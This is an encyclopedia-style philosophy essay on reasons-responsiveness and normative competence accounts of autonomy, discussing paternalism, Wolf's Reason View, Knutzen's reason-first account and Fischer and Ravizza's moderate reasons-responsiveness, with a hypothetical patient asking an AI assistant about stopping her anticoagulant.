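# Autonomy as responsiveness to reasons: reasons-responsiveness and normative competence accounts of autonomous choice

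## What does it mean for a choice to be autonomous?

A person has personal autonomy if she governs her own choices and her own life. The word "autonomy" joins the Greek *autos* (self) and *nomos* (law), and the Greeks applied it to cities that made their own laws. It became a common way of describing persons only in the European Enlightenment, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*. It owes its place in philosophy to Immanuel Kant, who used it narrowly to mean the capacity of a rational will to give itself the moral law. Personal autonomy is broader and has no special tie to morality. It covers choices such as whom to marry, which job to leave and which medicine to take, and most philosophers who write about it allow that an immoral person can be highly autonomous.

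"Autonomy" has several meanings. Andrews Reath, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* (1998), separates the capacity to govern oneself, the condition of actually doing so, an ideal of character, and a right to use the capacity without hindrance. He treats the capacity as the basis of the other three. John Christman, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), distinguishes basic autonomy, the minimal status of someone who can speak and answer for herself, from ideal autonomy, which perhaps very few people reach. Any plausible account of basic autonomy must grant it to most adults. Christman also points out that a person can be autonomous in general but lack autonomy in one part of her life. For example, a smoker who cannot quit may still govern the rest of her life.

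### Autonomy and interference

Whether a choice is autonomous matters because autonomous choices usually earn protection. Pugh (2020), in *Autonomy, Rationality, and Contemporary Bioethics*, describes the common view in Western medical ethics that doctors should typically respect a patient's autonomous refusal of treatment, even if they think it is bad for her. If her refusal is not autonomous and will harm her, the case for respecting it is much less clear. Respect for her choice is in addition to the respect that everyone owes her as a person. A victim of brainwashing still has a claim that others not hurt her or lie to her, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes, but many would deny that anyone has to go along with her demands.

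The protection is mainly against paternalism, which means interfering with a person, or substituting one's own judgment for hers, for her own good. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives three conditions. X acts paternalistically towards Y if X's act interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy, Y has not consented to it, and X does it only because X believes it will make Y better off or otherwise serve Y's good. X can interfere by using force, lying to Y, or withholding information that Y has a right to have.

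*Paternalism* (Arneson 1998) defines soft paternalism as the view that interference is justifiable only when the person's choice was not substantially voluntary. Hard paternalism is the view that interference is sometimes justifiable even when the choice was voluntary. In the standard example, which comes from John Stuart Mill, a man is about to walk on to a damaged bridge. In Dworkin's version, he speaks only Japanese and nobody on the bank can warn him. A soft paternalist may hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist has to let him go, while a hard paternalist may, at least sometimes, continue to hold him back.

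Most people feel a difference between the man who knows about the damage and the man who does not, whatever they think of hard paternalism. Knutzen (2020), in *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy*, explains the difference by arguing that the man who does not know is less responsible for his choice and its consequences, so he has a weaker claim to be left alone. Knutzen holds that the presumption against interfering with competent adults is strong but not absolute, and borrows Joel Feinberg's comparison of the autonomous person to a state, whose sovereignty is not absolute either.

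Pugh describes two errors in defining autonomy. Philosophers can set the standard so high that people lose authority over decisions others ought to respect, or so low that harmful decisions are protected when they shouldn't be. The first error is easy to make in good faith. Anyone who equates voluntary choice with autonomous choice can add a requirement to autonomy and so widen the range of cases in which a soft paternalist may intervene. The soft paternalist can still say, truthfully by her own standard, that she never overrides an autonomous decision.

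### Normative reasons

Some philosophers judge whether a choice is autonomous by how the person relates to normative reasons. A normative reason is a consideration that counts for or against doing or believing something, whether or not the person notices it. A motivating reason is the reason for which she actually acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a Chancellor, the British finance minister, who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason to introduce it, and it may also be her motivating reason. But if she introduces the tax because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks, her motivating reason is not a normative reason for her, as Chancellor, to introduce it.

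Normative reasons can conflict. The fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, but the fact that it will embarrass someone in the room is a reason to keep quiet. Whether one ought to tell it depends on whether either reason defeats the other. So a person can respond to a good reason and still do the wrong thing because she missed a stronger one.

Philosophers disagree about what makes a fact a reason for someone, and the disagreement matters for autonomy. On a simple desire-based view, a fact is a reason for someone to do something if it helps explain why doing it would get them something they want. For example, Ronnie wants to dance, so if a party will have dancing, that gives him a reason to attend. On a value-based view, the fact has to connect the action with something good or worth having. A man who cares nothing for his health may therefore be ignoring weighty reasons to look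 after it. On the desire-based view, he may have few such reasons, unless health serves something else he wants.

### Responding to reasons and responding to reasoning

On endorsement accounts, a person acts autonomously if she endorses the motive that moves her. A contented smoker, for example, wants a cigarette and is happy to want it. On historical accounts, autonomy depends on how she acquired the motive, so a desire does not count as her own if she would reject it once she saw where it came from. On responsiveness accounts, she acts autonomously only if she, or the process that produces her motives, can respond to the considerations that bear on what she does.

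Endorsement accounts have been the most influential, and Knutzen calls the wider family they belong to dominant. He names this family "formal" because its members define autonomy without requiring any ability to track what is really valuable or what there is really reason to do. By contrast, O'Shea argues in *Autonomy and Orthonomy* that autonomy does depend on responsiveness to reasons. Weimer argues similarly in *Evidence-Responsiveness and Autonomy* (2013) that someone who has set her own course in life, but cannot recognise and respond to evidence that she should reconsider it, lacks an important form of autonomy. Other philosophers hold that autonomy requires normative competence, a fairly stable ability to recognise and conform to the norms and values that bear on one's conduct.

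"Responsiveness" covers two ideas that give different results, and Sarah Buss and Andrea Westlund distinguish them in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002). Responsiveness to reasons requires the person, or the process behind her motives, to be sensitive to a sufficiently wide range of the reasons there are for and against her action. Responsiveness to reasoning requires her to be able to evaluate her motives in light of whatever else she believes and wants, and to adjust them accordingly. She can do this well even if her beliefs are false. For example, Othello believes that Desdemona has betrayed him, and much of what he does next follows from that belief and what he thinks honour demands, even though she is innocent and he has every reason to leave her alone.

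Buss and Westlund suggest two reasons for thinking that someone out of touch with the reasons fails to govern herself, rather than governing herself badly. The first is that when people do a thing badly enough, they hardly do it at all. This seems weak, since a bad government is still a government. The second, which is better, is that people generally want to do what they can justify to themselves and to others. If someone acts because she wrongly believes that her action fits this aim, then in one sense she never authorised what she is actually doing.

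Whether a choice counts as autonomous can depend on how we describe the agent's principle, as in a case of Michael McKenna's that Knutzen discusses. Tal wants to help his sick friend Daphne, but he takes a mislabelled bottle from the cabinet and poisons her. McKenna holds that Tal is not morally responsible for the poisoning but still acts autonomously, because his principle is to *attempt* to help innocent people who suffer, and he did attempt it. Knutzen replies that people's principles are rarely so modest, and that Tal, who cares about Daphne getting better, has failed to do what he set out to do. Knutzen seems right about what Tal cares about, but the example does not show whether failing at one's purpose amounts to losing control of oneself.

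The case for responsiveness to reasoning starts from indoctrination. If a woman's upbringing leaves her unable to question her own attitudes, her teachers seem to govern her, and she would seem no freer if they had happened to teach her the truth. She lacks the power to change her mind when she finds good reason to. This account more readily counts people with odd beliefs as autonomous, but it doesn't rely only on how things seem to them. Reasoning has standards, and as Buss and Westlund observe, a person can be mistaken about whether she is really reasoning. If she shields a belief from everything else she knows, she might not count as responsive to reasoning about that belief.

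Buss and Westlund also use Othello to make their main objection to the demand for responsiveness to reasons. Even if jealousy, vanity or a hot temper had made him *incapable* of taking in the evidence of his wife's innocence, they argue, he would still be the author of the killing and accountable for it, because his ignorance does not put anyone else in charge of him. This is hard to dispute as a point about authorship, but it is less clear that it carries over to the protection of choices. Nobody concludes from Othello's authorship that bystanders should have let him kill her, and the obvious explanation is that he was harming someone else. The example therefore leaves open whether people who harm only themselves, and who cannot take in the reasons against it, have the full claim to be left alone.

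### A patient who wants to stop her medicine

Suppose a woman has an irregular heartbeat, and her cardiologist has advised her to take an anticoagulant, a medicine that slows blood clotting, to lower her risk of a stroke. She asks an assistant (a conversational AI system that advises users or acts on their instructions) to help her plan to stop taking it. Suppose also that the cardiologist is right about the risk and that the evidence for it is strong.

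In the first version she denies the risk. She says that her heart flutters now and then but she is not going to have a stroke, and that doctors tell everybody this sort of thing. In the second she accepts the risk and can repeat the cardiologist's figures, but hates the treatment because of the bruises, the daily tablet and the feeling of being a patient. In the third she wants to stop and would like a schedule, but gives no reason.

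An endorsement theorist may treat all three versions alike if, in each, the woman is content to be moved by her wish to stop and has no wish to want otherwise. She then endorses her motive, and on a strict endorsement account the attitudes behind that endorsement, in Buss and Westlund's words, "need not be especially rational or well-informed". Her denial in the first version therefore does not make her choice less autonomous. Some endorsement theorists also require a motive to fit the person's longer-term plans, and a woman whose plans for the next ten years depend on staying well might fail that test in any of the versions. Knutzen thinks that formal theorists do well to accept that factual ignorance can reduce autonomy by degrees and, below some threshold, remove it altogether. The view that Pugh calls standard in bioethics already requires a person to act intentionally, with understanding,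 and free of controlling influences. Taking ignorance into account in either of these ways would cast doubt on the woman's autonomy in the first version but would not affect the second.

A theorist who thinks autonomy depends on a person's history would want to know something the case doesn't mention, such as whether a friend has spent months frightening her out of taking the tablets.

The versions differ more sharply on a responsiveness account. In the first, the risk of stroke is a strong reason to keep taking the medicine, and she is not responding to it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Buss and Westlund report Bernard Berofsky's idea that some inner states undermine autonomy by creating "barriers to objectivity", because they persist regardless of experience and new information. Her denial might be such a state, or it might be an ordinary mistake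 that a second conversation would clear up. Missing one reason does not prove that she lacks the ability to respond to it. She may do better if the question is responsiveness to reasoning, since stopping the medicine is a sensible conclusion for someone who dislikes tablets and sincerely believes that she runs no risk. She does worse if she accepts that an irregular heartbeat endangers other people but has no explanation for why she should be the exception.

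In the second version she has recognised the reason and weighed it against something else. On the desire-based view, her hatred of the treatment helps give her a real reason to stop, and perhaps a sufficient one. Someone with a value-based view might reply that bruises matter little compared with a stroke. But a person can weigh reasons badly and still be able to respond to them. Dworkin gives a starker example of two men who each jump out of a window, one because he believes that he will float gently to the ground and the other because he believes that it is important to be spontaneous. A weak paternalist, in Dworkin's sense, interferes with mistakes about facts but never with mistakes about values, and so may restrain only the first man.

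The third version gives an observer almost nothing to judge by, since the person choosing may have excellent reasons and not want to share them. English law has at times treated such silence as irrelevant. Pugh quotes Lord Donaldson's judgment that a competent patient may refuse treatment whether her reasons are "rational, irrational, unknown or even non-existent", a list that covers all three versions. But under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, decision-making capacity (the legal status of being able to make a particular decision for oneself) depends partly on the ability to weigh the relevant information. In one case under that approach, a judge found that a patient with anorexia lacked capacity because her fear of gaining weight left her unable to weigh the advantages and disadvantages of eating. Pugh sees a tension between Donaldson's rule and this approach, but not a contradiction, because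 the rule applies only to competent patients.

Mill's bridge example fits some of these cases better than others. The silent woman resembles the man who shares no language with the people on the bank, except that the assistant can ask her what she knows, and she can decline to answer. The woman who hates the treatment resembles the man who knows about the damage and means to cross. The woman who denies the risk has no counterpart in the story, because she does not believe her cardiologist's warning, and the man who does not know about the damage was never warned.

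## Does autonomy require the ability to see what is right and good?

Some people know all the facts that bear on a choice but cannot see why those facts matter. A few philosophers think that such a person does not fully govern herself, even if she happily endorses what she does. The idea owes a great deal to Susan Wolf's work on free will, although her own subject is moral responsibility. In *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*, Wolf (1987) proposes sanity as one condition of being responsible for what one does. She uses "autonomy" to mean a will that nothing outside the agent has determined, which is quite different from governing one's own life, and she thinks nobody has a reason to want such a will.

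### Wolf's Reason View

Wolf begins with what she calls the Real Self View, which holds that people are responsible for whatever they do out of their own values. It closely resembles the endorsement accounts of autonomy. As Russell (2024) explains in *Deep Responsibility and “Morality”*, Wolf objects that this view only moves the problem back a step, because we can then ask who or what is responsible for the person's values. One might then require a responsible person to be the ultimate source of her values. But Wolf argues that to be free of every influence, she would need the power to choose on no basis even when she has a perfectly good one. A swimmer who sees that she ought to save a drowning child would gain nothing worth having from the power to ignore this.

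In *Freedom Within Reason* (1990), Wolf defends a position between these two, which she calls the Reason View. On this view, a responsible person must be able to act in accordance with "the True and the Good", that is, to do the right thing for the right reason. Fischer and Ravizza (1992), in *Responsibility, Freedom, and Reason*, report that Wolf divides this into an ability of thought, to know what is right, and an ability of execution, to turn that knowledge into action. Madden (1992), in a review of *Freedom Within Reason*, notes that the good here includes aesthetic and personal goals as well as moral ones. Wolf also thinks that reason rules out some options but often leaves several good ones, so a person who sees clearly may still have to choose among them.

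Wolf's best-known example is JoJo, the son of a brutal dictator. JoJo learns his values from his father and as an adult behaves much like him. He endorses what he does, so he passes the test of the Real Self View. But his upbringing has left him unable to tell right from wrong or to correct his values, and Wolf concludes that he is not responsible for his cruelty. She thinks something similar explains why we don't hold the slaveowners of the 1850s, the Nazis of the 1930s and many male chauvinists of an earlier generation fully responsible.

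Many readers will find that list hard to accept, and the JoJo example is also open to doubt. *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility* (Faraci and Shoemaker 2010) reports that experimental data on people's intuitions about JoJo do not seem to support Wolf. This matters for Wolf because she aims to vindicate our ordinary understanding of responsibility. It matters less for someone who argues that blaming JoJo would be unfair whatever most people think.

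Gary Watson responds, as Russell also reports, by separating two kinds of responsibility. An action is *attributable* to a person if it shows something about her character or commitments. She is *accountable* for it if others can fairly hold her to account, for example by blaming or punishing her. JoJo's cruelty is plainly attributable to him. Wolf calls attributability a superficial kind of responsibility, and Watson replies that it is one of the core kinds.

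The Reason View treats good and bad actions differently. Wolf (1980), in *Asymmetrical freedom*, argues that someone who does the right thing for the right reasons is free even if she could not have done otherwise, whereas someone who does wrong is free and responsible only if she could have done otherwise. The swimmer deserves praise even if she understands the situation so well, and cares so much, that she is incapable of standing by. The same test applies in both cases, which is whether the person is able to do the right thing for the right reasons. Anyone who does so has that ability, but someone who does wrong may lack it. Wolf's example of a wrongdoer who has it is Rose, a professor who watches television when she ought to be grading papers. Rose can see what she should be doing, and nothing in her psychology prevents her from doing it.

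JoJo may be blameless and still govern himself. Wolf's conclusion therefore implies nothing about personal autonomy without a further premise that connects autonomy to blameworthiness.

### From responsibility to self-government

In "Freedom and Value" (1987), Paul Benson argued that free agency requires normative competence as well as acting from values one endorses. Knutzen (2020), in *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy*, classes Benson's early work and Wolf's book together as accounts of autonomy, which stretches Wolf's purpose a little. He points out that such accounts require a person to have certain abilities but don't restrict what she chooses, so she can be normatively competent and still choose badly.

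Benson later gave up this view and argued that autonomy requires certain attitudes towards oneself, such as self-respect or a sense of one's own worth. Buss and Westlund explain the idea's appeal in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If other people prevent someone from developing the self-respect or self-trust she needs to form her own point of view, the direction her reasoning takes is not really hers.

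Thomas Hill's example of the deferential wife, which Knutzen discusses, shows what normative competence accounts might miss. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and tends not to form interests of her own, and she is proud to live this way. She may be perfectly able to see the reasons for and against inviting a guest, but she seems to lack any sense that her own view counts. A sense of one's own worth isn't enough for autonomy either, since JoJo presumably thinks very well of himself. Knutzen argues that accounts like Benson's later one, which leave out the ability to respond to reasons, face many of the same difficulties as formal accounts.

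Knutzen calls his account "reason-first" because it puts the ability to track what matters ahead of authenticity, or whether a person's values are truly her own.

1. A person who chooses autonomously is responsible for her choice.
2. This responsibility goes beyond attributability. Others can fairly leave her to live with the consequences, and can credit or criticise her for how well she chose.
3. Nobody has that kind of responsibility unless she can recognise and act on the considerations that make her choice a good or a bad one.
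4. So nobody chooses autonomously without that ability.

Knutzen supports the first premise partly by looking at people with very few options. Joseph Raz imagines a man who has fallen into a pit and can decide only such things as when to nap. We might have thought less of him for wasting his talents on video games before he fell in, but it would be absurd to think less of him now for his lack of ambition, because his responsibility has shrunk along with his autonomy.

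Many formal theorists accept that autonomy brings responsibility, so they are more likely to dispute the second premise. They could say that an autonomous choice expresses who the person is, and that this is all the responsibility we need. Knutzen replies with the case of a precocious seven-year-old who wants to do something dangerous. Learning that she has worked out her own perspective on the world would give us some reason to let her go ahead, but learning that she was sensitive to the considerations that bear on her choice would give us a much stronger reason. As for the third premise, Knutzen compares a person who lacks this sensitivity to a blindfolded dart thrower, whose poor aim it would be pointless to criticise.

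The example of the child is persuasive, but the argument also relies on a claim about paternalism that Knutzen does not prove. He thinks the strong presumption against interfering with adults rests largely on their being accountable for their choices. Someone might hold instead that we should leave adults alone because they usually know their own interests best. Knutzen acknowledges this and says he is betting that such explanations are inadequate without his.

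### Ignorance of facts and ignorance of values

Knutzen's next argument starts from the claim, which several formal theorists grant, that ignorance of the facts can reduce autonomy. He borrows two examples from Alfred Mele. Connie chooses an investment plan while the company that sells it systematically deceives her. King George rules his kingdom against his own deepest commitments because his staff distort the information he receives. Both have less control over what they are doing than they think. But whether a choice is worth making depends on values as well as facts. Knutzen imagines a smoker who knows exactly how dangerous smoking is but doesn't know what is good for her, or that the danger gives her a reason to stop. She seems as blind, in the relevant sense, as a smoker who has never heard of the risk. Anyone who thinks that ignorance of facts reduces autonomy but ignorance of values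 does not therefore has to explain the difference.

Suzy Killmister, whom Knutzen cites as an opponent, holds that false factual beliefs tend to impair autonomy while false principles and values do not. One possible explanation is that factual ignorance can keep a person from achieving her aims, whereas mistaken values do not, because her aims are based on them. Connie wants a secure retirement, and her ignorance leads her to defeat that purpose. A person with mistaken values may achieve exactly what she set out to achieve.

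Knutzen's best answer comes from a different part of his dissertation, where he uses Samuel Scheffler's account of valuing. Scheffler holds that to value something, a person must believe that it is good or worthy and be disposed to have certain emotions about it, to regard those emotions as appropriate, and to treat facts about it as reasons for action. So someone who values her work thinks it deserves her effort, and she could be wrong. Knutzen infers that people who value things are committed to getting their values right, and that most of them care about this. If so, a person with badly mistaken values does defeat one of her own purposes, much as Connie does. This reply works well for someone who wants to live a worthwhile life but has a poor idea of what that involves. Both the reply and the parity argument are weaker for someone who does not care whether her values are correct.

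### Something to respect and something to promote

We believe that we should respect other people's autonomy and that it is good for people to have more of it. Knutzen argues that formal accounts have trouble with both beliefs.

Knutzen concedes that authenticity can explain part of why we should respect people's choices. If an unconscious, long-standing Jehovah's Witness needs a blood transfusion that we know she would refuse, we have a strong reason to honour her wishes. The reason would be weaker if she had only taken an interest in the religion for a couple of weeks. Authenticity can explain this difference, since the long-standing believer's refusal expresses who she is. But Knutzen doubts that it can justify the general presumption that people may make foolish and even ruinous choices about their own lives. He thinks this presumption makes more sense if people can see what is at stake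 and are answerable for what they do about it.

As for promoting autonomy, Knutzen points out that parents want their children to have good options and to be able to appreciate them and choose well among them. It is less clear why anyone should want to promote the bare capacity to endorse one's own desires.

This argument raises a difficulty for Knutzen himself. If autonomy is the *ability* to respond to reasons, then a person who chooses badly can still be autonomous, as he must be if autonomy is to protect bad choices. But an ability that someone never uses well doesn't seem very valuable. If autonomy is instead the *successful use* of the ability, it is clearly worth promoting, but then only wise people have it. Knutzen answers that autonomy is more than one thing. He follows the nineteenth-century philosopher T. H. Green, who distinguished the freedom that makes a person responsible from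 the freedom that consists in perfecting her rational nature. On this view, we owe respect to anyone who has enough of the ability, and we have reason to promote both the ability and its good use.

The solution is sensible, but it makes the argument less decisive. Once Knutzen divides autonomy in two, a formal theorist can make a similar division, and say that we should respect the choices people endorse and that we should also promote good judgement as a separate good. Knutzen can answer that his two parts belong together, because one is an ability and the other is the good use of that ability, while endorsement and good judgement have no such connection. This reply makes his account neater but does not refute the alternative.

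### How much the account assumes about value

Knutzen argues that all of this requires very few assumptions about the good. He assumes that some choices are better than others, and that what makes them better does not depend on the person's whim when choosing. He also assumes that the point of practical reasoning is to get things right, by which he means that people generally want to do what they have reason to do.

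These assumptions are compatible with all the main theories of what makes a life go well. Hedonists think that only pleasure ultimately matters. Others believe that things such as friendship and knowledge are good for people whether or not they want them, or that a good life develops human capacities. Even those who think that a good life consists in getting what one wants usually add that the wants must be those the person would have if adequately informed. On each of these theories, people can be mistaken about what is good for them.

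Wolf is similarly cautious. According to Fischer and Ravizza, she thinks her view conflicts only with strong forms of scepticism on which no set of values is better than any other by any standard independent of the person who holds those values.

The drawback of assuming so little is that Knutzen's account settles few cases on its own. Whether the patient who hates her anticoagulant is seeing her reasons accurately depends on which theory of value is true, and the account is neutral between such theories.

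### Cases against the account

Fischer and Ravizza argue against Wolf's asymmetry with two cases. In the first, Martha sees a child struggling in the water and jumps in to save it. Had she even considered doing nothing, overwhelming guilt would have forced her to jump in. She could not have done otherwise, and she deserves praise, as Wolf would agree. In the second, Joe decides to push a child off a pier. His accomplice Max, worried that Joe might lose his nerve, has secretly put a device in Joe's brain that would make him go through with it. Joe never wavers, so Max never uses the device. Joe could not have done otherwise either, yet he is surely to blame.

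Wolf could reply that she meant to excuse only people whose own psychology makes wrongdoing inevitable, and that Joe's does not. Fischer and Ravizza therefore change the case so that Max implants in Joe an irresistible desire to push the child, which would take over only if Joe hesitated. He doesn't hesitate, so the desire does nothing, and he still seems blameworthy. They conclude that Wolf generalised from too few examples. In her cases of blameless wrongdoing, such as kleptomania or a terrible childhood, whatever excuses the person also helps cause the action, whereas Joe's implanted desire plays no part in what he does.

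Fischer and Ravizza suggest that a weaker asymmetry might be true: when something actually at work makes an action inevitable, people are sometimes responsible for the action if it is good, but never if it is bad. But if every event follows from the past and the laws of nature, something like this is always at work, and nobody is ever to blame for anything. Wolf tries to head off this worry with a story about a God who wants to create people whose psychology leaves their choices open, and who happens to pick a world with deterministic physical laws. In that world, she says, Rose could have graded her papers in the sense that matters. Fischer and Ravizza reply that Rose is an easy case because so little is at stake. They ask whether we would blame a murderer if it were physically impossible for him not to pull the trigger.

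These criticisms count strongly against the claim that a blameworthy person must have been able to do otherwise, but much less against the claim that she must be able to see what is right. Joe can tell that drowning a child is wrong, and he has whatever capacities a person needs to be moved by that thought. A defender of normative competence can require those capacities and drop the condition that nothing would have stopped Joe from using them. None of Knutzen's three arguments depends on the asymmetry.

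One of Mele's examples raises a problem for autonomy in particular. A man deliberately cultivates evil values and makes himself insensitive to the good. Someone then brainwashes him and restores the ability he worked to destroy. Weimer, who reports the case in *Evidence-Responsiveness and Autonomy*, finds it implausible to call the results autonomous, because they are in no way the man's own. Wolf can accept this and keep her view of responsibility. She holds that responsible people "need simply to be a certain way", whether or not it was in their power to become so. On this view, if the man can now see that cruelty is wrong, we can blame him for any later cruelty.

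Knutzen replies differently. He favours a hybrid account of autonomy in which authenticity counts as well as responsiveness to reasons, so the brainwashed man has one part of autonomy and lacks another. This handles the case, but it fits poorly with two of Knutzen's other claims. He gives responsiveness priority partly because it helps to secure authenticity, and here it clearly hasn't. He also says that Connie and King George are no less autonomous if other people misled them on purpose than if they were misinformed by accident. It is then not obvious why the source of a person's insight should affect her autonomy when the source of her ignorance does not.

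If the brainwasher implanted good opinions that the man cannot question, the man still cannot respond to reasons and has merely acquired better habits. If the brainwasher restored his ability to weigh considerations, the man can apply it to his new outlook too, and may keep some of it and reject the rest. The longer he does this, the harder it is to say that his choices belong to the brainwasher. Mele's case is strongest against the autonomy of the man's first few decisions after the procedure.

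Weimer's own objection is that people who direct their lives do not always aim at the good. A forger, for example, might build her life around selling fake paintings. When dealers start testing the age of the canvas, she might notice and change her methods, or carry on as if nothing had happened. A forger who can adapt seems to differ in autonomy from one who cannot. Weimer argues that Wolf's theory cannot explain this difference because it concerns only the ability to respond to the *right* reasons, the ones that flow from the good.

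Someone who can see the good may still ignore it. A forger who knows that fraud is wrong and commits it anyway can be fully autonomous on Knutzen's account. A forger who adapts brilliantly but cannot see anything wrong with fraud is a harder case. Knutzen measures autonomy by how much rational control a person has, and he counts moral reasons as well as reasons that concern the person's own good. He can therefore say that this forger is more autonomous than one who misses the evidence about canvases, and less autonomous than one who also understands what she is doing to her victims. That ranking seems right. Wolf cannot say this so easily, because her theory is about whether a person can do the right thing for the right reason, and this forger cannot.

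The most serious challenge is Buss and Westlund's claim that Othello would still be accountable if jealousy had blinded him, because it casts doubt on whether blindness to reasons has anything to do with self-government. They think that anyone who denies the claim must accept a conclusion that is hard to believe. If Othello is excused because his character made his mistake inevitable and he never had control over the forces that formed it, then it seems we must excuse everyone whose choices result from a character they did not make.

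Wolf would reject that last step in the case of good actions. The swimmer's character also determines what she does, and Wolf thinks she deserves full credit for it. On Wolf's view, Othello would be excused because his character cuts him off from the truth. For wrongdoing, though, Wolf accepts much of what Buss and Westlund regard as an unwelcome consequence. She holds that a person is not to blame if her psychology really does determine her to act badly.

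Knutzen can use Watson's distinction to give a less drastic answer. The killing is attributable to Othello, since it shows what he is like and nobody else made him do it, and in that sense he is its author. Knutzen agrees that we owe a certain respect to people who live by a perspective of their own, even if they respond poorly to reasons. But he denies that such authorship gives someone a strong claim to be left alone when she is about to harm herself. He thinks she also needs a threshold level of responsiveness to reasons. Buss and Westlund would reply that Othello is accountable as well, and this disagreement rests on different intuitions about him.

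Their disagreement is about an Othello who *cannot* see the truth. Shakespeare's Othello might be more like Rose, having every ability he needs but failing to use it, in which case Wolf would blame him too. Wolf concedes that we are often unsure how difficult it was for someone to do otherwise, and that we therefore cannot always know whether a person is responsible.

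## What does it take to be responsive to reasons?

Wolf concedes that we are often unsure whether a wrongdoer could have done better, so it would help to know what this ability consists of. Fischer and Ravizza, the critics of her asymmetry, give a detailed answer in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). Like Wolf, they write about moral responsibility. They usually take a responsible person to be a suitable target for what P. F. Strawson called the reactive attitudes, such as gratitude and resentment. Their central idea is that we can find out what someone can respond to by asking what she would have done if her reasons had been different.

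### Strong, weak and moderate responsiveness

Suppose a woman steals a coat. Fischer and Ravizza call the psychological process that led her to steal it, such as her deliberation, the "mechanism" of her action. On their account, how responsive the mechanism is depends on what she would do if the same kind of mechanism operated in other possible situations where she had sufficient reason not to steal. A sufficient reason here is one strong enough to justify leaving the coat.

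- It is strongly reasons-responsive if, given sufficient reason not to steal, she would recognise the reason, choose accordingly and leave the coat.
- It is weakly reasons-responsive if there is at least one possible situation in which she would do all of this.
- It is moderately reasons-responsive if she would recognise sufficient reasons in a regular and understandable pattern, and there is at least one possible situation in which she would act on such a reason.

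The strong standard is too strict for moral responsibility. It applies to the woman's actual situation as well as hypothetical ones, so if she already has sufficient reason not to steal, she fails the test simply by stealing. Nobody would be responsible for knowingly acting against a sufficient reason, and ordinary weakness of will would become an excuse.

Fischer and Ravizza used the weak standard as a first approximation, but it is too lax. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* discusses a shoplifter who passes it because he would refrain from stealing in some possible situation, which hardly seems enough to make him responsible. Fischer and Ravizza call this the "problem of strange patterns". They solve it by separating receptivity, the ability to recognise sufficient reasons, from reactivity, the ability to act on them. The moderate standard requires a good deal of receptivity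 and very little reactivity.

### The price of a ticket

In *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, Coates and Swenson (2012) adapt an example to show what regular receptivity involves. Eric is thinking of buying a ticket to the Super Bowl. He would recognise a price of $1,000 as a reason not to buy it, but not a price of $1,001, $2,000 or $5,000. If the $1,000 price would stop him, he is weakly responsive to reasons. But he seems to recognise that reason only by accident. He doesn't seem to understand what is wrong with paying $1,000, because anyone who did would see that paying $2,000 is worse.

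Eric therefore fails the moderate standard, unless an observer who knew his values and beliefs could make sense of the pattern. If he thought the $2,000 tickets included a flight and a hotel, for example, it would make sense for the lower price to put him off and the higher one not to. Fischer and Ravizza also want the pattern to have some grounding in reality. A man who refused every ticket over $1,000 because he believed large sums of money attract demons would be consistent, but his refusals would have little to do with the real reasons against spending so much.

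Fischer and Ravizza do not require perfect responsiveness, since everyone makes mistakes, and they leave it to judgement how much regularity to require. They do require that some of the reasons a person can recognise be moral, so someone who could see nothing against theft except the risk of prison would not qualify. But the reason that would move a person to act differently need not be moral. A thief who understands that she is wronging the shopkeeper, but who would stop only if she saw a policeman, meets both requirements.

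### A blind spot

A person can recognise many reasons and still be unable to recognise one that bears on what she is doing. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, imagine a man called Tony, who slaps someone to amuse his friends. Tony can see that other people's pain is a reason not to slap them, but he inexplicably cannot see this about his victim. He recognises plenty of reasons and sometimes acts on them, so he seems to pass the test for moderate reasons-responsiveness. Yet it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason that he could not recognise.

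Fischer and Ravizza could say that such an odd gap makes Tony's pattern unintelligible. But then he would not be responsible for slapping anyone else either, even when he saw that it would hurt.

They could also deny that such a gap is possible by claiming that anyone who can recognise one reason of a given type can recognise them all. Todd and Tognazzini find this plausible. If a friend admits that he shouldn't have broken his promise to Jim, but says he cannot see what was wrong with breaking his promise to Jill, we would probably conclude that he was being obstinate. However, Todd and Tognazzini can rebuild the counterexample with a Tony who never recognises pain as a reason but recognises all other kinds of reason. If pain is the only reason not to slap someone, he still passes the test and seems blameless.

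Another repair is to require that the person be able to recognise the sufficient reason actually present. This seems right, but it makes the test harder to apply, because her good judgement elsewhere no longer settles whether she passes. The patient who accepts that an irregular heartbeat can cause strokes in other people, but denies that it can cause one in her, has a gap rather like Tony's. She might be unable to see the risk to herself, or she might be obstinate, like the friend who broke his promises.

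### Why the theory assesses mechanisms

It would be more natural to ask whether the *person* responds to reasons than whether her mechanism does. Fischer and Ravizza ask about the mechanism because of cases like Joe's. Joe pushes a child off a pier on his own, but Max has a device that would have forced him to do it if he had hesitated.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on compatibilism gives a gentler version. Frank Zappa is playing the banjo. He would normally be happy to switch to the guitar if Jimi Hendrix came in and asked him to. But a demon, Jerry Garcia, wants to hear the banjo and will take control of Frank at the first sign that he is about to stop. With Jerry there, Frank would keep playing the banjo even if Jimi asked for the guitar. He therefore seems unresponsive to reasons, even though Jerry has done nothing and Frank is playing because he wants to.

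The solution is to consider only the mechanism that actually produces Frank's playing, which is his own deliberation and desires. We then imagine this mechanism operating without Jerry and ask what would happen if Jimi made his request. Frank would pick up the guitar, so the mechanism is responsive to reasons. Similarly, a glass packed so well that it cannot break is still fragile, because it could easily break without the packaging.

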